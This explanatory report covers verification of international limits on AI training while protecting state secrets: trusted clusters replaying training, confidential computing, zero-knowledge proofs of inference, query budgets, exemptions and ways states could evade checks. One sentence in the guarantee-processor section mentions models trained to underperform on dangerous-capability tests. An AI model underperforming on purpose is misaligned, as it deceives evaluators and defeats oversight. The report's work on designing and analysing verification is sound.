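A cap limits how much data a device can send, but a short message can still reveal something important. The upload limits that Redwood Research proposed for model weights would not protect source code or dissidents' e-mails. A rival could learn from a single bit whether a site runs a military model. Cankaya considers even a leak of fewer than ten bits potentially serious when the inspector's computers handle weights and customers' data.

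The state therefore needs to predict a report's contents as well as keep it short. Baker and colleagues suggest that a state that knows which tests the inspector will run can work out some of the results in advance, then check that the inspector takes nothing else. The results are still useful to the inspector, who didn't already know them.

Measurements are harder to predict than hashes. The state could put its own power meter beside the inspector's and let out only a figure rounded to the nearest 10 watts. If the meters showed 412.4 and 412.7 watts, both would give 410, and any other figure would be suspicious. But if the state's meter showed 414.9 watts, the inspector's device could plausibly report either 410 or 420, so the reported figure could carry one bit of secret data. Rounding to the nearest 100 watts would make such cases rarer but give an honest inspector a less precise figure.

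## Testing secret workloads without showing them to the inspector

A gateway's hashes stop a data centre's operator from rewriting its records, but they don't show whether a model obeys the rules. An agreement might limit the amount of computing used in a training run, ban certain training data, or require a model to pass a safety test before release. To check compliance with any of these rules, someone has to examine the weights, code and data, which the inspected state most wants to hide.

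Most proposals would have a program examine secret workloads in a sealed facility and release only its verdict. Baker and colleagues would have the program check whether the declared code and data produced the declared model, and separately whether the model, code and data satisfy the rule. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed an early version in 2023, in which a developer keeps records of a training run and inspectors repeat parts of it.

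### One challenge from start to finish

Suppose an agreement limits any training run to 5 × 10^26 operations. The state wants to show that its 90-day run on 100,000 chips complied, without revealing the total of 3.1 × 10^26. It saves a snapshot of the model every hour, which divides the run into 2,160 segments. A challenge could go as follows:

1. Each hour during the run, the state sends the inspector a salted commitment to the latest snapshot and to the code and data that produced it.
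2. After the run, the two sides pick a segment by coin flip, say the 1,337th.
3. The state's couriers take encrypted drives to a trusted cluster, a small computing facility that both sides have secured. The drives hold the snapshots from the start and end of that hour, the code, the data and the salts.
4. The cluster recomputes the commitments. If they differ from the ones the inspector received, the state has changed its records.
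5. The cluster loads the earlier snapshot, repeats the hour of training and compares the result with the later snapshot.
6. An agreed program counts the segment's operations, compares the count with the state's log, and checks the log's total against the limit.
7. Only the word "pass", "fail" or "fault" leaves the building, and the cluster erases the data.

As with usage logs, the state could hide the length of the run by sending commitments on idle days too.

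The repeated training will not match the original exactly, because of rounding. Baker and colleagues report that in some training experiments, random hardware variation was small compared with the signs of cheating. Using a cluster with fewer chips would add further differences, so the two sides would have to agree on how large a mismatch to accept.

Replaying training is slow. A cluster of 1,000 equally fast chips would need 100 hours to repeat one hour of this run. The inspector would need about 60 challenges, or 250 days of replay, to have a 95% chance of catching a state that had falsified 5% of the segments. Checking a model's answers is much quicker, because each challenge covers only one prompt and its answer.

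### Who controls the machines and the room

In the trusted cluster that Baker and colleagues describe, the inspector supplies, secures and operates the chips and other equipment, so it can trust the verdict. The inspected state controls the outer room. It blocks wires and radio signals, watches the operators' screens, and searches everyone who leaves. A hidden circuit in the inspector's chips might copy the weights, but it could send out only as much information as the verdict could carry.

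This protection would fail if the inspector later took the machines home, because a drive can retain data after an erase command. The state should therefore insist that no device that can store data leaves the building intact. Someone could also bribe the guards, but Baker and colleagues point out that a state already runs that risk in its own data centres.

Harack and colleagues' mutually verified data centre likewise depends on both sides having checked the facility. Scher and Thiergart estimate that their similar "mutually trusted data center" is one to six years away. They suggest using on-site staff with little outside contact, and think low-tech measures could work soon if governments had the political will. Developing chips that both sides trust could take much longer.

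To reproduce the state's results closely, the cluster needs the same kind of chip that the state used. If one of the state's own companies made that chip, the inspector may suspect that it contains a hidden circuit that approves false records. Baker and colleagues suggest that the state could convert its code to run on chips the inspector trusts. The inspector could instead emulate the suspect chip in software, but one expert they interviewed warned that this would take about 10,000 times as much computing and be practical only at very small scales.

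### False records that pass a replay

A successful replay shows that the declared code turns one snapshot into the next, but not that the state trained the model that way. Baker and colleagues give the example of "training" code that ignores the learning process and overwrites the weights with values hidden in the training data. The cluster would run this code and get a perfect match. Someone therefore has to check that the code really trains a model, and a program inside the cluster could do much of this checking.

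A state could also join records from two different runs. Only the segment containing the join would fail a replay, and 60 random challenges among 2,160 segments would have less than a 3% chance of including it. A low-compute test of every segment, such as checking for a sudden jump in the weights, works better.

Other tests make false records harder to construct. The agreement could require random starting weights and a random order for the training data, so that the state could not choose either to produce a planned result. The cluster could also check whether each snapshot has memorised the data most recently used to train it, as a genuine one should. But random ordering doesn't suit training in which the model generates its own data as it learns. Researchers have tested these defences in only a few experiments, and Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be impossible to prove that no other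 training history could have produced the same weights.

### Confidential computing and the guarantee processor

Confidential computing could replace the guarded room with an encrypted area inside a chip. The state would supply its encrypted model and the inspector its encrypted tests. Only a program that both sides had read in advance could decrypt them, and the chip would sign the result. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

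Companies already offer related services. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes one from Microsoft that runs a language model in protected memory and publishes which versions of the model and software it has approved. The attacks on Intel and AMD processors mean that such a service alone is too weak to protect a state's best model, but inside a trusted cluster it would give the state a second line of defence if a guard failed.

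*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes checking workloads where they run, so nobody would have to carry snapshots to another building. A guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and everything else, with access to all the data and instructions that pass in or out. Processors on many chips could combine their records and sign a statement that a model's training used fewer than a set number of operations, without giving the exact figure.

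The state would have to trust a sealed device with all its secrets. Early versions may also have to compromise on security and support only simple rules, according to the proposal. Safety tests are a particular problem for every method described here, because a developer might train a model to perform badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and nobody can reliably prevent this.

| Method | Where the secrets are during the check | What the inspected state relies on | Readiness |
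|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted cluster | In a building both sides secure | Its own guards, walls and searches | One to six years, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| Confidential computing | In encrypted memory | The chip's maker | In commercial use, but vulnerable to known attacks |
| Guarantee processor | Beside the AI chip | A published design and a supervised factory | A proposal |
| Zero-knowledge proof | On the state's own computers | Mathematics and the proving software | Prototypes |

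### What zero-knowledge proofs cost

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that someone did a calculation correctly, without revealing its secret inputs. A simpler test shows how checking a calculation can take less work than doing it. To test whether C is the product of two large tables of numbers, A and B, the checker picks a random list of numbers r and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. This avoids multiplying A by B, and a wrong C will almost always fail. Proof systems for AI models apply random tests to numbers the prover has committed to, and zero-knowledge systems also add random masks to hide those numbers.

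These proofs were impractical for large models until recently. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) puts the time to prove a single 2,000-token reply at about 23 days. In November 2026, Anthropic and its academic collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype they tested on the 400-billion-parameter model Llama 4 Maverick. The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). FlashProve takes about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens on one H100 (about 110 tokens a second).

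*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports how much time and computing FlashProve needs. The provider first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 17 seconds. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model. At that rate, a state that proved one request in a thousand would need 7% to 9% more computing.

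FlashProve hides the weights, but it is designed for a customer who already has the prompt and the reply. To keep that text secret, a state would have to run the checks inside its own facility or extend the proof to hide the text. The proof also covers less than a full replay. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, notes that it checks only one token of a reply by default, and that it doesn't check the random choices a model makes between possible words. An optional setting checks every token by a looser standard. A thief could hide stolen data in the unchecked random choices.

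Solberg's own system, Sable, proves every token of a reply, including the random choices. Proving 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents. But Sable is not zero-knowledge, and an inspector could recover the weights from about 20,000 proofs, which would cost about $1,300 in total. Sable also requires a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, and this version was 8.3% worse on a standard measure of predicting text.

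A faster method may also leak weights. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover commits to every step of a calculation and reveals only a random path through it. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 388 seconds for an older system's full proof. Each 3.4 MB proof includes the weights along that path, so an inspector would collect a little more of the model with every challenge.

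Proofs of training are less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models with up to 13 billion parameters and takes 131 seconds to answer a 512-token challenge. At that speed, a full batch of 4 million tokens would take about 12 days, and the run in the example contains roughly 8 million such batches. Committing to the weights takes another two minutes or so per billion parameters, which would be more than two days per snapshot for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters.

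The type of agreement therefore determines how useful the proofs are. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests they could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Under a complete pause on training, inspectors would need evidence that data centres were running only permitted models. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) considers it feasible to use current methods to prove which version of a model is running. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, argues against putting most effort into checking inference alone, because verifying training would allow some training to continue. Neither kind of verification is ready for use in a treaty, and a pause today would probably mean shutting data centres down, according to David (in Somerville) (2026) in *Recent work on AI workload verification*.

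### How much a verdict gives away

A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, and less if the inspector can predict it. If the inspector is already 99% sure that the state will pass, the average information in the verdict is:

−0.99 × log₂(0.99) − 0.01 × log₂(0.01) ≈ 0.08 bits

An inspector who can keep choosing new questions will learn far more. Suppose they want the size of a secret model with fewer than a trillion parameters. They first ask whether it has more than 500 billion. If the answer is yes, they ask about 750 billion, and if no, about 250 billion. Each answer halves the range. Ten answers give the size to within a billion parameters, and 40 give the exact number, because 2^40 is about 1.1 trillion.

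A list of limits agreed in advance prevents most of this. If the 40 questions cover evenly spaced limits up to a trillion, there are only 41 possible sets of answers, because a model that exceeds one limit also exceeds all the lower ones. The answers carry at most 5.4 bits and narrow the size to a range of about 24 billion. An agreement with a single limit needs only one question.

The state's reviewers should still read every question on the list, because even a one-bit answer can reveal a secret. A question such as "Is the twelfth binary digit of the parameter count a one?" has no connection with any rule. A test of whether a military model recognises a certain person's name could expose an informant. Baker and colleagues suggest that the approved program could let tests run the model without giving them access to individual weights.

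Safety tests make this review difficult, because a state that knows the questions can prepare its model for them. The two sides can partly solve this problem if the state commits to its model and the inspector commits to its questions before the review. The state's reviewers then read the questions inside the cluster, before any result leaves. They can object to a question, but they can't change the model. The inspector would have to write new questions for the next model, because the state has already seen these.

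The agreement also needs a query budget, a yearly limit on the total number of bits in all verdicts. Combining 40 tests into one overall pass or fail uses one bit instead of 40. Naming a failed test takes about five more bits, which the agreement could allow only when the model fails. Baker and colleagues warn that tests with kilobytes of output could leak algorithms or small amounts of training data. An inspector investigating an ambiguous result would want such detailed output, so the agreement should specify who can approve an increase in the budget.

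### Who keeps the evidence

Replaying training requires the state to keep snapshots as well as the traffic that the gateway hashed. A snapshot that can restart training includes the optimiser's working values as well as the weights, and might be 20 TB for the model in the example. The 2,160 snapshots would then fill about 43 petabytes. Anyone who stole one snapshot would have the model, and stealing the whole archive, with its code and data, would also reveal how the state had built it.

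Stored prompts can also leak. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes how the security researcher HD Moore sent AI providers prompts containing fake secrets and watched for anyone who tried to use those secrets. The test revealed a breach or misuse, and OpenRouter disconnected three providers. One of them apparently sold only services protected by confidential computing.

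The inspected state should hold the archive on its own territory, under its own keys. The inspector doesn't need a key, because the commitments prevent the state from changing the records, and failure to produce them can count as a violation of the agreement. For users' data, Baker and colleagues suggest that large organisations could keep their own logs and submit them on request, while small users could be exempt. That would spread the secrets across many places, so an intruder could not steal them all at once. The state should also keep a spare key outside any tamper-proof enclosure, because a false alarm that wiped the enclosure could otherwise make the evidence unreadable.

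The state needs to keep records only until the inspector has had a chance to challenge them. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping data that shows no discrepancies for perhaps days. If the inspector chose which records to check every week, the worst-case archive would shrink from 1,260 petabytes for a year of traffic to about 24 petabytes. The state could then delete the text and keep the commitments. Some methods need extra records, but these can be small. *TOPLOC* stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, about twice the size of the text, so that a checker who has the model can test whether the declared model produced an answer.

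Early deletion would hamper later investigations. If a whistleblower reported a violation six months later, the hashes would remain but the records behind them would be gone. The inspector could instead pick a random sample from the hashes, without seeing the data, and the state could keep only those records for longer. The inspector should pick the sample after the state has committed to the records, because a state that knew the choice in advance could cheat whenever it expected no check. Keeping one record in a thousand would add about 1.3 petabytes a year, and anyone who broke into the archive would find only a small fraction of what users had written.

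## What confidentiality costs the inspection

Other protections besides early deletion also take evidence away from the inspector, because a state can't hide information from a hostile inspector without hiding it from an honest one. Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors who can read a data centre's code need no new hardware, while a state that keeps them out must wait years for devices that both sides trust. Until those devices exist, each protection makes some violation easier.

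| Protection | Violation it makes easier | Other evidence | Main weakness of that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt military sites | Secret training on lawfully held chips | Production records, satellite images, intelligence | Records and images don't show what the chips compute |
| Coarse or delayed logs | Training disguised as other work, or finished before anyone checks | Tests for sudden gains in ability, whistleblowers | A secret model may never face an outside test |
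| No power to disable | Open violation, or use of smuggled chips | Production records, counts of lost chips | Evidence alone doesn't stop a chip |
| Host control of equipment | Tampering with chips or monitors | Random inspections, cameras | One altered chip may be enough to steal a model |

### A 2% exemption

Suppose a state owns 5 million AI accelerators, about a quarter of the world's, and an agreement exempts 2% of them for military use. The inspector could not see what those 100,000 chips were doing. At the speed and utilisation assumed in earlier examples, they could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days.

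Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits that four treaty proposals would place on training runs. The strictest limit is 10^24 operations, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would gather most AI chips into monitored facilities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* sets the limit at 10^25, and both *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* set it at 10^27.

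| Limit on a training run | Time for 100,000 exempt chips to reach it | Exempt chips needed to reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 7 hours | 79 (0.002% of the stock) |
| 10^25 operations | 3 days | 790 (0.02%) |
| 10^27 operations | 289 days | 79,000 (1.6%) |

A 2% exemption is therefore large enough for a state to break any of these limits within a year. Harack and colleagues suggest that an agreement could start with a capped number of exemptions and lower the cap over time. They also point out that the size of the exemptions may show rivals how much of a state's computing is military.

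Production records could help enforce the cap. If they show that the state received 5 million chips and inspectors count 4.9 million at declared sites, at most 100,000 can be at exempt ones. But the records have gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to their owners, and they expect further tracing to leave about a million unaccounted for, ten times the exemption in this example. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips, but warn that governments may be able to make companies falsify their records.

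A single site with 100,000 H100-class chips would be hard to hide from satellites. It would need 150 to 200 megawatts, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite images reliable for finding data centres above about 10 megawatts, where cooling equipment makes them distinctive. Their evidence is one image classifier, which found every site above that size and missed all four below it.

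The state could instead divide the chips among 20 sites that each draw about 6 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart think a state determined to cheat could easily afford this even if it made the run 30% more expensive. The seabed would be a worse hiding place. Teague and colleagues found power and cooling manageable there, but large training runs need constant repairs. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a run on 100,000 chips would have an unexpected interruption about every half hour, and technicians can't reach a sealed capsule. Teague and colleagues consider underground or disguised industrial sites more likely.

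Finding an exempt site doesn't prove a violation, because the site is legal. The inspector would need a spy or an insider to learn what it was computing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests rewarding whistleblowers and offering their families asylum. The proposal is modelled on a US financial regulator's programme that pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Harack and colleagues expect whistleblowing to be useful in fields such as academic research in open societies, but not in militaries or secret government projects, where a state can choose loyal staff, limit who knows about the violation and threaten potential informants. Whistleblowers are therefore least useful at the sites that a military exemption would cover.

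A narrower exemption could keep the chips' location secret while still showing whether they comply. Aarne and Petrie suggest that an air-gapped military data centre could release only minimal, verifiable statements of compliance. Harack and colleagues want research on data centres in containers, which the military could move to undisclosed locations while some form of monitoring continued. Both ideas depend on equipment that nobody has yet proved secure enough.

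### Coarse and delayed logs

If a log contains only rough measurements, a state may be able to disguise training as inference. Scher and Thiergart think slowing training by about 20% might be enough, which would add 18 days to a 90-day run. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by more than that and mostly failed, but their detector had far more detailed readings than such a log would provide.

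Totals can also hide extra work. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that needs 10^25 operations may use 1.5 × 10^25. An inspector who sees only the larger total can't tell whether the extra 0.5 × 10^25 operations came from this repetition or from a second, secret workload.

Scher and Thiergart suggest giving inspectors temporary access to the code. The inspectors would record the chips' power use while confirming that the code was permitted, and afterwards check only that the power readings still matched. The state would have to show its code again after any major change.

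If logs were released after a year's delay, a state could finish a prohibited 90-day run and use the resulting model for about nine months before the first records appeared. Harack and colleagues suggest starting with long delays and shortening them gradually. They think even checks made years later might deter some misuse of AI weapons.

Other evidence could reveal the model sooner. Scher proposes testing models for gains in ability that their declared training can't explain. Aarne and Petrie point out that publicly releasing a secretly trained model would reveal the training. But neither kind of evidence would expose a model that stayed inside an intelligence agency.

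### Chips that nobody else can disable

Without a remote lock, a state can break the agreement openly. If it used a million declared chips for one training run, the run would pass 10^26 operations in about three days. The inspector might know within hours, but sanctions would take much longer to have any effect.

Koopmanschap and Barten propose cutting power to the chips as a last resort. Their preferred system gathers the chips into monitored facilities, where an operator can shut everything down from a single point. This protects the state from remote sabotage, but a state that decided to leave the agreement could expel the inspectors and keep the power on.

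Smuggled chips are harder to deal with because they keep working if they don't need licences. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state could let some of its chips "go missing" and secretly use them. Suppose a state normally loses 1% of its 5 million chips each year through breakdowns and theft. It could move up to 50,000 to a secret site and report them as ordinary losses. Aarne and Petrie would require owners to send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, which would make it much harder to falsely report breakdowns.

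### Equipment under the host's control

The inspected state guards the building and can tamper with the equipment between visits. Random inspections are a good defence against large-scale tampering. If the state had altered 1% of the chips, a random sample of 300 would probably include at least one of them, as in the search for hidden circuits, but inspectors would still have to recognise the tampering.

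Spot checks would be much less likely to catch a small theft. Aarne and Petrie point out that stealing a powerful model from a protected system may require tampering with only one device. Examining 300 chips out of 100,000 would have a 0.3% chance of finding that device. Host control is therefore a modest problem for a limit on large training runs, but a serious one for a rule that a dangerous model must never leave its data centre.

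More monitoring would help. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips record when they lose power, so that the state must explain any period when someone could have opened them. Scher and Thiergart propose pointing cameras at the chips and having both sides watch everything that passes through the gates, as the START nuclear treaty allowed. These measures would reduce some of the privacy that host control protected, since power records reveal outages and maintenance schedules.

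### Keeping civil and military computing apart

Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres inside sensitive military facilities. Harack and colleagues explain that an inspector learns little of value by walking past racks of AI chips but may learn a great deal by walking past an advanced weapon. They want states to separate data centres from sensitive military facilities now, because moving a data centre after signing an agreement could be slow and expensive. Scher and Thiergart also advise keeping AI chips apart from other power-hungry computers, because mixing them would make readings of a building's total power use much less informative.

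Separation would reduce the need for exemptions at sites that are secret only because of what is next to them. Where the computing itself is secret, armed forces would still have to let inspectors into buildings that contain their models, or ask for an exemption. The notes to the draft superintelligence treaty mention the opposite approach, in which an agreement would treat AI data centres as military facilities because of the threat they could pose.

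Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules for AI weapons to remain politically very difficult. Nearly any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy counter it, and the owner could install different software after an inspection. Exempting AI weapons would weaken a limit on training less than exempting a military data centre would, because processors scattered among drones lack the fast connections that a large training run needs. But it would leave a large gap in any agreement about how weapons should behave.

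### Several checks instead of one

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They want redundancy so that if one layer fails, the others still work. An inspected state could use the same redundancy to bargain for a less intrusive version of each layer.

Harack and colleagues show why this might work. If a violation has a 20% chance of evading one check and a 5% chance of evading another, it has a 1% chance of evading both, provided the checks are independent. Three independent checks that each missed 22% of violations would together also miss about 1%.

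The calculation fails if one trick defeats every check. Suppose that in one case out of ten, the state could move the whole project to a site exempt from all the checks. Its overall chance of escape would rise from 1% to about 11%, and improving the checks at other sites would barely reduce it.

Harack and colleagues also warn that several mechanisms together may harm a state's security more than any one alone. Adding mechanisms lowers the overall chance of missing a violation, because their individual chances of missing it multiply, but it also increases the total leak. Three monitors that could each leak 1.6 bits a day could leak 4.8 bits in total. Leaks from interviews are even harder to limit, because a nervous engineer may reveal secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. The state therefore benefits from extra layers only if each reveals much less than the single strong check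 they replace.

Aarne and Petrie would rely more on automatic checks by the guarantee processor in the chip's sealed enclosure. These checks could be detailed enough that the inspector would lose little accuracy. If two rival blocs couldn't agree on a supplier, each could provide its own processor, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this redundancy might raise the cost of security from, say, 5% to 10%. It would also bring back the danger of someone disabling the chip remotely, because a malicious processor could lock the chip by deliberately giving a wrong answer.

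### Would rivals accept any of it?

A sceptic could argue that these tradeoffs hardly matter, because no major power will give a rival access to its best computers. On this view, states will agree only to terms they can already check with satellites and spies.

The history of arms control offers some support for this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that the arms control agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, overflights, seismographs and intelligence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did not adopt its model inspection agreement until thirteen years after its founding. In the 1990s, the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. Scher notes that any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection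 of any facility in another member state, and that state cannot refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

Other precedents contradict the sceptic. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), nearly all states agreed to disclose their nuclear energy sites to the IAEA, and some accepted cameras and inspectors near sensitive centrifuge designs. The United States and Russia let each other's inspectors stand close to their missiles. Under New START, the host opened the front of a missile but kept the warheads under a soft cover, so inspectors could count them without learning their technical characteristics.

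A cloth cover is easy for both sides to understand, but nothing as simple exists for hiding a computation. Inspectors would also lose more by relying on outside evidence in AI than they did in nuclear arms control, because a satellite can count missile silos but can't measure the size of a training run. The sceptic's argument is therefore convincing for early inspections of military data centres, where states have the most to hide and the protective technology is least mature.

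Confidentiality doesn't rule out every agreement, because states could choose a rule that needs less inspection. Aarne and Petrie point out that effective tracking of the chip supply would be enough to verify a cap on each country's total data-centre computing, without special features in the chips. Such a cap would be crude, because it would restrict hospitals and armies alike, and each state could still train whatever its permitted chips allowed. But the inspected state would have to disclose only how many chips it had, not what it did with them.
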